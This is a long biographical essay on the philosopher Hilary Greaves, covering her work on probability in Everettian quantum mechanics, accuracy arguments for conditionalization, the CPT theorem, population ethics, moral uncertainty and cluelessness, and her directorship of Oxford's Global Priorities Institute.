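# Hilary Greaves: career and work, from the philosophy of physics to the Global Priorities Institute

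## Training and early work: probability in a branching universe, to 2010

Hilary Greaves is a British philosopher at the University of Oxford whose work covers the foundations of quantum mechanics, the theory of rational belief, and ethics. Greaves was the founding director of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) from 2017 to 2022. GPI, an Oxford research institute that closed in July 2025, studied which problems someone who wants to do the most good should work on. Much of the decision theory in that later work goes back to Greaves's earlier career in the philosophy of physics.

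Greaves took a BA in physics and philosophy at Oxford in 2003 and a PhD in philosophy at Rutgers University in 2008, supervised by Frank Arntzenius. Greaves came to specialise in the philosophy of physics mostly by default. In an interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), Greaves explained that the subject had been central to the undergraduate degree and continued into the doctorate.

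Two concepts from the theory of rational choice recur throughout Greaves's work. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who trusts a forecast of a 30% chance of rain has a credence of 0.3 that it will rain. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the same person, a ticket that pays £10 if it rains and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 0.3 × £10 + 0.7 × £0, or £3. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if someone's preferences among options obey certain rules (for instance, whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C), then there is exactly one set of probabilities on which that person always prefers the option with the higher expected value. One can therefore infer probabilities from choices without first deciding what probability is.

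### A universe in which every outcome happens

Textbook quantum mechanics has two rules for how physical systems change. A system left alone changes smoothly and deterministically, and it can be in a superposition, a combination of states that would ordinarily exclude one another. An electron's spin, for instance, can be in a combination of "up" and "down". When someone measures the spin, the second rule applies, and the superposition collapses at random to one or the other. Each component of the superposition has a number called its amplitude. Under the Born rule, the probability of each outcome is the squared size of its amplitude.

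But a measuring device is made of atoms, and a measurement is a physical interaction like any other. If the smooth rule governs measurements too, the device and its observer should also end up in a superposition, and no collapse should occur. This contradiction between the two rules is called the measurement problem.

The Everett or many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, removes the contradiction by dropping the collapse. After the measurement, the device reads "up" on one branch of the world and "down" on another, with a copy of the observer on each. In the version Greaves works with, the splitting needs no extra law. Branches emerge through decoherence, the process by which interaction with the surroundings stops the components of a large superposition from interfering with one another. The interpretation's great attraction is that it leaves the equations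 of physics as they are, whereas the main rival solutions add to them or change them.

The Everett interpretation has difficulty explaining probability. If "up" and "down" are both certain to happen, it seems senseless to say that "up" has a one-in-three chance. Even if it made sense, one might expect the chance to be one half, since there is one branch for each result. The mathematics still gives each branch a number, called its branch weight, that equals the ordinary probability. Everettians (believers in the interpretation) have to explain why anybody should treat that number as a probability.

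### Caring about branches

In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch proposed to recover probability from decision theory, and the philosopher David Wallace worked the proposal out in detail. Greaves wrote the first version of *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* in July 2003, the year of the BA, and published it in 2004. Greaves started with a more basic question than was usual in the debate, asking what anyone would lose by giving up probability. Believers in a branching universe would have no guide to action, since every option leads to good results on some branches and bad results on others. They would also have no evidence for the theory, since a prediction that everything happens somewhere fits any observation. Greaves held that if branch weights can do both of these jobs, whether to call them "probability" is a question about words.

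Wallace and Simon Saunders, another philosopher of physics, had tried to save the ordinary notion by arguing that an observer about to split should feel uncertain which outcome to expect. Greaves disagreed. Suppose Alice is about to measure a spin and knows the whole physical story, including that one of her successors will see "up" and another will see "down". All three philosophers held that personal identity consists only in physical and psychological continuity. If so, there is no further fact about which successor will be Alice, and so nothing for her to be ignorant of. By 2007 Greaves accepted that talk of uncertainty could be legitimate, but still held that the Everett interpretation could do without it.

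Greaves replaced uncertainty with care. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued that what matters in a person's survival is that someone in the future is continuous with them in the right ways. A person who splits has several such successors and has reason to care about them all, but must weigh their interests against each other when they conflict. On Greaves's view, a rational agent cares about each successor in proportion to the weight of its branch. Savage's mathematics then applies unchanged, with many actual successors in place of many possible ones, and the "probabilities" in the formula measure how much the agent cares about each successor.

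How an agent weighs branches can change what she should choose. Suppose she can take either a bet that pays £30 on a branch of weight 1/3 and nothing on a branch of weight 2/3, or a sure £12 on both. Assume, for simplicity, that only money matters and that every pound matters equally. If she goes by branch weight, the bet is worth 1/3 × £30 = £10, and she should take the £12. If she counts her successors equally because they are equally real, the bet is worth half of £30, or £15, and she should take it.

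Greaves called this rival rule Egalitarianism, and it exposes the weak point in Deutsch's proof. Deutsch first shows that branches of equal weight deserve equal care, which an Egalitarian accepts. When the weights are unequal, one can carry out the measurement through an auxiliary system, so that the losing result occurs on two branches of weight 1/3 each and the winning result on one. There are now three equal branches, and the bet is worth £10 under either rule. To get the same value for the direct measurement, which has two branches, Deutsch needs a premise that Wallace named Measurement Neutrality: a rational agent does not care how a device carries out a measurement, so long as the quantity measured, the initial state and the payoffs are the same. But the two procedures produce different numbers of successors, which matters to an Egalitarian. Greaves concluded that one cannot simply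 assume the premise.

Greaves instead argued against Egalitarianism from the physics. Decoherence picks out the branching structure only approximately, so it does not fix a number of branches. A slight change in how one divides up the quantum state can greatly alter the count while barely changing the total weight of each outcome. How finely to divide is partly a matter of choice. Much branching is also continuous, because it depends on quantities such as position. In the example, a description with three winning branches and one losing branch would make the bet worth £22.50 to an Egalitarian, and no fact about the world makes that description wrong and the two-branch one right.

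After rejecting branch counting, Greaves could think of no other systematic rule that conflicted with branch weights and depended only on the physics. She therefore concluded, more modestly than Deutsch, that caring about branches in proportion to their weight is close to a basic principle of rationality. It has no serious competitor, but it cannot be proved to someone who doubts it. She compared it with self-interest. Nobody can prove to a person that their future self deserves special concern, but few people see that as a reason to stop caring.

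### Conditionalization and accuracy

That dealt with action, but the 2004 paper offered only a conjecture about evidence. Supporting it required a general account of how evidence bears on belief. Under the standard rule, conditionalization, a person who learns some evidence E should set their new credence in a claim H equal to their old credence in H given E, which is their old credence in "H and E" divided by their old credence in E. Most philosophers who work with credences accept the rule, at least for ordinary cases, but they agree much less about why it is right. One well-known defence, the Dutch book argument, is that a bookmaker who knows that someone plans to update differently can offer that person a series of bets that each look fair when offered but together guarantee a loss. Critics reply that losing money is a practical misfortune and need not be a fault in one's beliefs.

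In "Justifying conditionalization", a 2006 paper in *Mind*, Greaves and Wallace based their argument on accuracy instead of money. Before the evidence comes in, an agent chooses a policy that specifies which credences to adopt in response to each possible piece of evidence. Greaves and Wallace proved that conditionalization is the policy with the highest expected accuracy, judged by the agent's present credences. The paper is one of only two in formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief, listed on *Hilary Greaves' home page*.

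Suppose a claim has a prior credence of 0.5, and a test is right 80% of the time whether the claim is true or false. Inaccuracy here is the squared difference between the credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

| Policy | Credence after a positive / negative result | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 |
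| Jump to certainty | 1 / 0 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 |
| Ignore the test | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.25 |

The result requires an accuracy measure on which every set of credences has at least as much expected accuracy, calculated from those same credences, as any fixed alternative. It must have strictly more if conditionalization is to be the only winner. Squared error meets this condition, so someone whose credence is 0.8 minimises expected squared error by staying at 0.8. Plain distance from the truth doesn't meet it, and gives the three policies in the table expected errors of 0.32, 0.20 and 0.50, so jumping to certainty wins. A defender of the theorem has a decent reason for excluding such a measure, since it would favour moving from a credence of 0.8 to certainty without new evidence. But the exclusion is a premise about what accuracy is, and anyone who rejects it can avoid the conclusion.

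### Evidence for a branching theory

In *On the Everettian epistemic problem* (2007), Greaves applied this machinery to the evidence for quantum mechanics. Much of that evidence is statistical. Physicists repeat an experiment many times, and the frequencies of the outcomes match the predicted probabilities. If quantum mechanics is a theory of chance, the match supports it because a match was likely according to the theory. On the Everett interpretation, every possible set of frequencies was certain to occur on some branch, whether or not it matched the predictions.

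The obvious way to extend conditionalization to the Everett interpretation treats each result as something the theory predicted with certainty. Greaves called this rule Naive Conditionalization and took it to be refuted by an absurd consequence, that credence in the theory rises whatever the result. Suppose someone divides credence equally between the Everett interpretation, on which a match has weight 0.9, and a non-branching rival, on which a match has a chance of 0.3. Under the rule, a match raises credence in the Everett interpretation from 0.5 to about 0.77, and a mismatch raises it to about 0.59.

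The proposed replacement, Extended Conditionalization, uses the branch weight wherever the usual formula has a chance. A match then raises credence in the Everett interpretation to 0.75 and a mismatch lowers it to 0.125, just as they would if the weights were chances. Greaves's defence assumes that a rational agent who believes in branching already bets and plans by branch weights. Given that assumption, the usual arguments for conditionalization carry over. The bookmaker can still guarantee a loss for anyone who updates in another way, but the loss now falls on every branch. In the accuracy argument, a policy's expected accuracy becomes its average accuracy across branches, weighted by how much the agent cares about each.

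Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, asked Greaves why somebody's degree of care about a branch yesterday should affect what its inhabitants ought to believe today, particularly when the experiment took place before they were born. Greaves answered that after a measurement, but before seeing the result, an observer has already split and really is uncertain which branch they are in. Ordinary credence therefore makes sense again, and it still has to match the weights. Greaves argued that believers in ordinary chance also take it as basic that credence should follow chance, and that dividing credence equally among branches fails for the same reason as dividing care equally.

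Greaves and Wayne Myrvold, also a philosopher of physics, then tried to remove the suspicion that the approach assumes the theory it is meant to test. *Everett and evidence* (Greaves and Myrvold 2008, published as a book chapter in 2010) sets out an account of confirmation for people who do not know whether the world branches. In the talk *Solution(?) to the Everettian Evidential Problem* (2007), Greaves described the method as using the decision theory of Savage and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which makes no assumptions about physics. De Finetti had studied a bettor who regards the order of results in repeated trials as irrelevant. Such a person bets exactly as if each trial had the same unknown chance, and moves the estimate of that chance towards the observed frequency with each new result. The mathematics does not require that only one result be real, so "unknown branch weight"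 can replace "unknown chance", and an experimenter can then learn about weights from frequencies in the same way as about chances.

In this route to the Born rule, the experimenter learns from data which weights to use, whereas Deutsch's route fixes them in advance by proof. Dawid and Thébault (2014) argued that, because of this difference, Greaves and Myrvold's version is empirically viable, while Deutsch and Wallace leave no basis for rejecting the Everett interpretation if the data contradict the Born rule. They still doubted the scientific value of Greaves and Myrvold's version.

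### The critics

The philosopher Huw Price attacked the analogy between branching and ordinary risk. Only one outcome of an ordinary gamble will be real, but in a branching world they all will be, so an agent may reasonably care about how outcomes are distributed across branches, much as a citizen may care about how income is distributed as well as about its average. If the prize in the earlier bet were raised to £39, its value by branch weights would be £13, more than the sure £12, but someone might still refuse the bet because a successor would actually end up with nothing. Price raised a related worry about evidence using a version of the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which an experimenter wakes a sleeper once or twice depending on a coin toss and erases the memory of any earlier waking. Many philosophers think the number of wakings should affect the sleeper's credence about the coin. If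 so, it is fair to ask why the number of copies of an observer should make no difference in a branching world.

The 2004 paper already contains part of a reply. Greaves conceded that a preference for one overall pattern of branches over another can be consistent, but pointed out that so can a preference for one pattern of chances over another, and decision theorists rule out many of those as irrational. The Everettian asks only for the same treatment. Caring about successors in proportion to branch weight is then no more arbitrary than maximising expected value under ordinary risk, provided the two situations are alike. Price denies that they are, and the argument gives someone who cares about fairness among successors no reason to stop.

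In *The Probability Problem in Everettian Quantum Mechanics Persists* (2015), Foad Dizadji-Bahmani challenged the dismissal of branch counting. The paper disputes branching indifference, a premise in Wallace's later version of the proof, which holds that a rational agent does not mind a split as such if every resulting successor gets the same reward. Dizadji-Bahmani argued that Wallace had not shown that rationality requires this, and that counting branches is a rational policy that violates it. The paper also distinguishes the claim that there is no number of branches from the claim that nobody could find it out. A second defence, *In Defence of Branch Counting in an Everettian Multiverse*, followed in 2018 and names Greaves's 2004 paper among the work it opposes.

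This objection is more serious for Greaves than for Deutsch or Wallace. They offer a proof from premises, whereas Greaves declined to assume the key premise and argued largely by eliminating rivals, so her argument would be in doubt if one of those rivals proved viable. One can reply, from decoherence, that if the number of branches depends on how finely someone chooses to describe the world, there is no correct number to be ignorant of, and a rule that values the same bet at £10, £15 or £22.50 depending on the description cannot guide a choice. That seems right on the decoherence account of branches that Greaves assumes. A defender of counting has to find a physical reason for preferring one description. Others have tried to support branching indifference directly. Alastair Wilson, in *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, treated the branches as alternative possible worlds,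 which would also restore the ordinary sense of chance.

In a 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Wiblin asked whether the multiverse was "an open and shut case". Greaves accepted the phrase only for the question of probability, saying that probability raises no difficulty at all for the Everett interpretation. The status of the branching structure seemed to Greaves a subtler and more interesting issue, though probably not a fatal one. Greaves described the interpretation as fairly uncontroversial among physicists who had thought about it, possibly for poor reasons, and as "very much a minority view" among philosophers of physics. Greaves had by then been out of the field for about ten years and did not know how many people the arguments had persuaded.

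### The CPT theorem

The doctoral thesis, *Spacetime Symmetries and the CPT Theorem*, concerned symmetry in physics rather than branching. CPT refers to three operations: swapping particles with their antiparticles (charge conjugation, C), reflecting space as in a mirror (parity, P) and reversing the direction of time (T). Experiments have shown that the laws of nature are not symmetric under P alone, or under C and P together. According to the CPT theorem, however, any quantum field theory that conforms to special relativity must, under some standard technical assumptions, be unchanged when all three operations are applied at once. Greaves found this puzzling. Physicists usually explain a symmetry of space and time by some feature that spacetime has or lacks, and a spacetime that fits relativity could have a built-in direction from past to future. Yet the theorem seems to imply that no relativistic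 theory can make use of such a direction on its own. It is also odd that a fact about space and time should involve an operation on charge. In "Towards a geometrical understanding of the CPT theorem" (2010), Greaves looked for a geometrical explanation, using a simpler version of the theorem for classical fields. Greaves suggested that a direction of time differs from other spacetime structure because it cannot be represented by a tensor field, the kind of mathematical object from which such theories are built. A related 2009 paper with Arntzenius explored a classical counterpart of Richard Feynman's idea that antiparticles are particles travelling backwards in time, which would make the swap of particles and antiparticles part of time reversal itself. The 2010 article won Greaves the James T. Cushing Memorial Prize in History and Philosophy of Physics for 2012, by which time Greaves was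 already turning to ethics.

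## The move from physics to ethics, about 2008 to 2017

After the doctorate, Greaves worked at Oxford, holding posts at Somerville College and Merton College, and became a professor of philosophy there in 2016. *Hilary Greaves*, an undated University of Oxford page for a project on climate change and discounting, lists Greaves as an associate professor, presumably because it predates that promotion. Greaves's home page does not date the college posts, but it includes notes for Oxford undergraduate lectures on special relativity from early 2010.

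*Professor Hilary Greaves*, a profile on the video lecture site MASSOLIT, wrongly names Greaves as co-author, with the philosopher William MacAskill, of a 2020 book on moral uncertainty. MacAskill wrote the book, *Moral Uncertainty*, with Bykvist and Toby Ord. The confusion is understandable, since Greaves had published a paper on a related subject with Ord in 2017.

### Leaving physics

In the 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Greaves traced her change of field to the practical questions that first drew her to philosophy, such as what reasons there are for acting one way rather than another, and whether someone's rationale for a policy makes sense. After a few years of research, she felt that she was "just ticking the boxes" of an academic career, as each new article on physics grew out of the last.

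Universities reward a steady flow of publications, which is easiest to maintain by staying in the same area. Greaves described a "quite embarrassing period of two or three years" when she was in effect a first-year graduate student again and avoided anyone who might ask what she was working on. She already had tenure, so the gap did not threaten her job, but she had not planned it that way and was therefore reluctant to advise people without tenure to do the same. Some of her earlier training was still useful. Her work on many-worlds probability and conditionalization had given her a thorough grounding in decision theory, and she had a stronger mathematical background than most philosophers, which made it easier to work with economists.

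The dates on Greaves's lists of papers and courses broadly fit this account but suggest a gradual change. Greaves lectured to first-year undergraduates on moral philosophy in autumn 2013 and taught a graduate seminar on value theory early in 2014. Two more physics papers came out in January and February 2014, one with David Wallace on symmetries and one with Teruji Thomas on the CPT theorem. The first papers in ethics followed in 2015. Journals are slow to publish, so the last physics papers may report work that Greaves had finished some time before. Greaves published no papers between December 2011 and October 2013, which may reflect the unproductive years. Greaves's 2018 remark about being out of the field for ten years is right for the debate over many-worlds probability, but not for the philosophy of physics as a whole.

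### The epistemic imps

"Epistemic decision theory" (2013), which ended that gap, is about rational belief rather than physics or ethics. The earlier theorem with Wallace had treated rational belief as maximising expected accuracy, in cases where the facts do not depend on what anyone believes about them. Greaves now considered cases where they do.

Decision theorists already had a similar puzzle about action, called the Newcomb problem. A transparent box holds £1,000, and an opaque box holds either £1 million or nothing. Someone may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a very reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box only if she expected this person to leave the transparent one. According to causal decision theory, which is based on what an act brings about, one should take both, because the contents are fixed and the transparent box adds £1,000 either way. According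 to evidential decision theory, which is based on what an act is evidence for, one should take only the opaque box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who do so get £990,000 on average, and people who take both get £11,000. Greaves sided with causal decision theory, and she estimated that most philosophers who have thought hard about the problem do too.

Both theories have counterparts for belief, with accuracy in place of money. Greaves tested them on a case in which Emily walks through a garden and plainly sees a child playing on the grass. Emily knows that ten more children, the epistemic imps, are in a summerhouse nearby and can read minds. She also knows that if she is certain there is a child in front of her, each of the ten will toss a coin to decide whether to come out, and that if her credence in this is 0, all ten will come out.

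Suppose we score Emily by squared error, adding up the errors on all eleven claims. If she believes that the first child is there, she makes no error on that claim, but her best credence for each of the other ten is 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25 each and 2.5 in total. If she denies that the first child is there, she makes an error of 1 on that claim and none on the other ten. To maximize overall accuracy, she should therefore deny what she can plainly see, which almost anyone would call irrational. Wiblin took this to be a trade of accuracy now for accuracy later. Greaves corrected him, since Emily holds all eleven beliefs now, so counting only present beliefs doesn't avoid the problem.

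A variant of causal decision theory handled most of the puzzle cases in the paper, but no theory Greaves could construct gave the intuitively right answer in cases like this one. She found that unwelcome. The argument for conditionalization had relied on the idea that believing rationally means aiming at accurate beliefs, and if no such theory matches the ordinary idea of rational belief, that assumption may be wrong. The theorem still holds in the ordinary cases it was meant for. Greaves did not pursue the problem. Asked in 2018 whether it mattered, she said she did not think it had more practical relevance than other abstract research, and added, "If I did, I might still be working on it."

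### Effective altruism and population ethics

By then Greaves drew her research questions largely from effective altruism. Effective altruism is both the project of using evidence and reason to find and act on the ways of doing the most good, and the social movement around that project. In the interview Greaves did not explain how she first came across the movement, but her courses and talks show her getting steadily closer to it. In the summer term of 2015 she taught a graduate seminar on population ethics with Theron Pummer and Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders. Pummer and Ord both belonged to a population ethics project at the Future of Humanity Institute, another Oxford research centre. The same year she spoke on "Repugnant interventions" at the movement's EA Global conference in Melbourne. Early in 2017 she taught a seminar on the philosophical foundations of effective altruism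 with Frank Arntzenius, her former doctoral supervisor, and later that year she became the first director of GPI.

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. It matters whenever a choice affects who is born, including choices about having children, climate policy and the risk of human extinction. Much of the subject is axiology, the theory of which states of the world are better than others. Two simple theories are that the best outcome is the one with the highest total welfare, or the one with the highest average welfare.

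Each view has a consequence that most people reject. On the total view, a world of ten billion people with excellent lives, at a welfare level of 100 each, would be worse than a world of more than a trillion people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. The average view avoids it but has a worse problem. If a thousand people live at level 100, adding another thousand at level 10, all glad to be alive, lowers the average to 55. Adding ten people whose lives are torture, at level −100, lowers it only to about 98, so on the average view it would be better to add the tortured people.

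Other philosophers have tried to hold that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. But suppose we could add a person at wellbeing level 100 or the same person at level 50, without affecting anyone else. If both additions leave the world exactly as good as before, they must be equally good, although the first is plainly better for that person and worse for nobody. Theorems now prove that no theory can have all the features people want. Greaves accepts the total view. In 2018 she called the repugnant conclusion less bad than the alternatives, while granting that reasonable people could disagree. She also pointed out that a life barely worth living need not be long and drab. It might be a good life that lasts one second, or one in which great joys just outweigh great suffering, and intuitions about these three kinds of life may differ.

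Totals and averages of welfare make sense only if one can compare one person's welfare with another's. This is hard if welfare consists in getting what one prefers. Alice's and Bob's preferences show how each of them ranks outcomes, but not whether Alice gains more than Bob loses. The economist John Harsanyi proposed using extended preferences, such as a preference for being a fisherman with a fisherman's tastes over being a banker with a banker's. Greaves and the philosopher Harvey Lederman examined the idea in two papers, "Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being" (2016) and "Aggregating extended preferences" (2017). They found extended preferences less obscure than critics had supposed, but doubted that these preferences could supply the comparisons that a preference-based theory of welfare needs. People may also differ in their extended preferences, and combining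 these into a single ranking raises a problem related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

### Acting without knowing which theory is right

Someone may study all of these conflicting theories and remain unsure which is right. In *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* (2017), Greaves and Ord asked what such a person should do. They studied a rule that extends expected value to moral theories by multiplying the value each theory gives an option by one's credence in that theory, then adding up the results. They showed that as the number of lives at stake grows, this rule increasingly favours whatever is recommended by the total view and its close relatives, the critical level views, which count an additional life as good only to the extent that its welfare exceeds some fixed level. This holds even for someone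 who thinks these theories are probably false.

To see why, suppose someone has a credence of 0.95 in the average view and 0.05 in the total view. Ten billion people live at level 100, and an option would add many more at level 60. On the total view, each extra person adds 60 units of value, without limit. On the average view, the option is bad, but the average cannot fall by more than 40 points, however many people are added. Suppose also that a one-point fall in the average counts as a loss of ten billion units, so that the two views agree when the population stays the same. The average view's loss then stays below 400 billion units. If the option adds more than about 117 billion people, which humanity's future could easily contain, the total view's gain outweighs that loss even after each is weighted by credence.

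A different exchange rate would change the number at which this happens, but the total view would still eventually determine the verdict. The rule needs some exchange rate, though, and as Greaves acknowledged in 2018, some philosophers doubt that there is one, since neither theory specifies how its stakes compare with the other's. The rule also cannot handle theories that do not assign numbers to outcomes. Someone may also object to the rule because they find it absurd that a theory they think is 95% likely to be false should decide the matter. Critical level views complicate the verdict further, because if the critical level were 70, the extra people at level 60 would make the world worse. The answer can therefore depend on how someone divides their credence among these views.

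### Cluelessness

Greaves had based her donations on the recommendations of GiveWell, an organisation that estimates how much good charities do per dollar. She told Wiblin and Harris that, like many donors, she used to look at the measured benefits and assume that the unmeasured effects would more or less cancel out. She came to think this picture was seriously misleading, so she started to work on cluelessness. People are clueless in this sense when they cannot tell which of their options has the better consequences overall, because the distant effects are so hard to foresee.

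In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves began with the trivial example of helping an old lady across a road. The help slightly changes the timing of both people's journeys home, and so the timing of other people's days. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is enough for a different sperm to fertilise the egg. A different person is then born, who does different things and has different descendants. These effects will almost certainly be larger than the benefit to the old lady.

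The good and bad effects are unlikely to cancel out over the centuries, because they add up like the steps of a random walk. If 10,000 independent effects of size 1 are each as likely to be good as bad, the expected size of the net effect is about 80, and it grows with the number of effects. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will make the world better.

Greaves called this simple cluelessness and argued that it is harmless, because people can base decisions on expected value. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator in the 22nd century, but it is just as plausible, for the same reasons, that refusing to help would. If someone gives both possibilities equal credence, they cancel out in the comparison of expected values, so the choice depends on the foreseeable benefit.

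The philosopher James Lenman had objected in 2000 that this reasoning needs a principle of indifference, which tells people to give equal credence to possibilities when their evidence favours none of them. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. If all one knows about a book is that its cover has a single colour, the principle seems to recommend a credence of 1/2 that it is red if the options are "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if the options are ten colours. Greaves accepted this and agreed that nobody knew how to state the right restrictions. But she pointed out that people reason this way soundly about an unfamiliar coin, and that the standard statistics of medical trials depends on similar assumptions. She thought that two stories that match in every detail were as clear a case for equal credence as a coin toss.

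Her example of complex cluelessness is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a bednet charity that GiveWell ranked among the best. The standard calculation counted only the deaths of children under five that the nets prevent. Saving those children also affects population size, because they may have children themselves and because parents may have fewer children when child mortality falls. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign-funded health services may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own. There are reasons to expect that giving would make the distant effects substantially better, other reasons to expect that it would make them substantially worse, and no clear way to weigh these against each other. The opposing reasons do not mirror each other as the dictator stories do, so no plausible principle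 of indifference applies.

The exact credences now matter a great deal. Suppose the direct benefit of a donation is worth 1 and its distant effects are worth either +100 or −100. The donation's expected value is 1 if the credence in the good outcome is 0.5, 21 if it is 0.6, and −19 if it is 0.4. A donor with no grounds for choosing among these credences cannot tell whether the donation does good or harm in expectation.

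A traditional theorist of credence would reply that a rational donor has some precise credence and should act on it. Greaves allowed that this might be right, but it doesn't explain the discomfort that many thoughtful donors feel. She therefore explored the idea that such a donor should have a set of credences, say everything from 0.4 to 0.6. On one rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative does better on every credence in the set. Both giving and not giving are then permissible, so the donor is like Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good meals, but most people can pick one of two equally good things without distress. On a stricter rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative does better on any credence in the set. Neither option is then permissible, but that doesn't explain the feeling of being clueless either. Greaves thought the most promising account was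 that it is indeterminate whether each option is permissible, so the donor wants to do what is permitted but it isn't settled which act that is.

Greaves offered this part of the paper tentatively and ended it by doubting her own diagnosis. Choosing a degree course or a job also involves good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, yet someone paralysed by every such choice would seem unwell. She therefore suggested that either donors should worry less or something else explains their discomfort.

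In *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, Yim argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is therefore a more serious problem than Greaves believes. It is hard to find a purely simple case. Helping someone across a road might encourage kindness in others, or it might hold up drivers and make them impatient, and these possibilities are not symmetrical. *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is directed at Lenman but contains a possible reply to Yim. On this view, the bare suggestion that a rescued child might be an ancestor of some future Hitler gives no reason to revise an estimate of one life saved, unless somebody shows that the rescue makes such an outcome more likely. This reply does not rely on a principle of indifference, whereas Greaves makes the stronger claim that equal credences are rationally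 required.

The reply works against unsupported stories, but it has less force where there is some real argument for a general tendency, even a slight one. Greaves set no threshold for how strong such an argument must be to make a case complex, so the border between simple and complex cases is probably vague. Moving it would make more everyday acts complex, but the bednets case would still be complex.

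In 2018 Greaves still followed GiveWell's recommendations when she donated. She said that defending this choice requires judging that most of a donation's important effects come from the lives it saves, and that those effects are good on balance. She had become less confident about comparing charities with different aims. She used to think she could choose between a malaria charity and an animal charity by deciding how much a human life matters compared with a year of a cow's suffering. But if lives saved are only a proxy for a donation's long-run value, she would also need to know how much long-run value goes with each life saved, which GiveWell's figures do not include.

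## Founding and directing the Global Priorities Institute, 2017 to 2022

GPI grew out of the effective altruism movement, and its founders were philosophers. People at first called it the Institute for Effective Altruism. Michelle Hutchinson, who had run Giving What We Can, another of the movement's organisations, did the practical work of setting it up at Oxford. In December 2017, according to *Michelle Hutchinson hopes to shape the world* (Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris, 2017), Greaves was already the director and William MacAskill was one of the researchers, but the university did not yet recognise GPI as a separate body, and Greaves's official employer was the Future of Humanity Institute. Her directorship therefore dates from 2017, although GPI did not formally become an Oxford institute until January 2018. The University of Oxford announced the opening on 6 April in *Global Priorities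 Institute opens at Oxford* (2018).

Hutchinson wanted GPI inside a university partly because some talented researchers would work on these questions only in a post that kept an academic career open to them. She also worried about effective altruism's reputation. Advocates of cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope of reviving them, had won press attention before much of the science existed and had been dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields, who then tried to shut them out. She thought effective altruists could easily provoke the same reaction by giving quick answers to questions that academics had studied for decades.

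Running the institute within a university was expensive and slow. Oxford required GPI to have the money for a whole contract before it could hire anyone, so a permanent post needed an endowment of about £5 million. GPI won some small academic grants but no large ones, and it relied on philanthropists. According to Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute*, in February 2018 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £2,410,953 over five years for research fellows, operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars. The University of Oxford announced that the financier Luke Ding had committed over £1 million, which secured posts for Greaves, MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen, and that the investor Shamil Chandaria had committed another £1 million. Open Philanthropy later recommended a further $3,298,715 to hire more early-career researchers.

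### Building an academic field

GPI aimed to establish global priorities research, the study of how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, as an academic field. Hutchinson noted that academics had mostly asked whether people should be effective altruists at all, and GPI wanted to move on to the question of how to be one.

The institute published a research agenda at the end of 2017 and a much revised one in February 2019. Its researchers met in working groups, brainstormed a topic from the agenda and drew up a ranked list of papers worth writing. This is unusual in philosophy, where people mostly choose their own topics and write alone. Hutchinson planned for them to spend half their time on the shared agenda and half on whatever they liked, so that they could still publish in the leading journals and get jobs elsewhere. In late 2018 the institute listed that year's topics,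 which included the indirect effects of charity, coordination among donors, and whether economic growth is still desirable when new technologies bring catastrophic risks.

By the academic year 2018–19, the main focus of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) had become longtermism, roughly the idea that the most cost-effective way to do good is to influence the very far future. GPI counted 13 working papers in its report for that year, most of them on this theme. To draw in outsiders, it held two-day workshops where people could present an idea in as little as three minutes, brought 14 early-career researchers to Oxford for up to eight weeks in the summer, and set up doctoral scholarships named after Derek Parfit in philosophy and Tony Atkinson in economics.

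GPI's economics side was slow to develop. Every Oxford institute must belong to a faculty, GPI belonged to philosophy, and economists wanted to be in an economics department. At the time of the 2018–19 report, all of GPI's researchers with doctorates were philosophers, although some of its associates and visitors were economists.

Greaves spent much of her time running GPI. When Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020) asked her in *Hilary Greaves on Pascal’s mugging, strong longtermism* what GPI's research had changed her mind about, she could not name a question on which she had reversed her view. She had mainly learned from the research how many other questions the important ones depend on.

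### Colleagues and the 2019 volume

*Effective Altruism: Philosophical Issues* (2019), which Greaves edited with Theron Pummer for Oxford University Press, was the first book on GPI's publication list. Greaves had herself been working on the complaint that effective altruists consider only what individuals can do, and so miss changes that people can only bring about together. Hutchinson described her response, which uses the example of buying meat. If a shop orders chickens in batches of 50, a single purchase will probably not change how many birds die. But it has a 1 in 50 chance of triggering an order for 50 more, so its expected effect is one bird. Greaves thought people should judge joining a protest in the same way. This answers the claim that individual contributions to collective action are pointless, but it doesn't settle whether effective altruists overlook such opportunities in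 practice.

Greaves wrote "On the desire to make a difference", published in 2024, with MacAskill, Mogensen and Teruji Thomas, who had earlier worked with her on the CPT theorem. The question behind it is whether cautious altruists should avoid trying to prevent human extinction. In 2018 Greaves told Wiblin and Harris that the answer depends on what the altruists are cautious about. Someone who wants to be sure of making a difference should avoid this work, since one person's contribution will almost certainly not change the outcome, but someone who mainly wants the world not to turn out terribly has more reason than usual to help.

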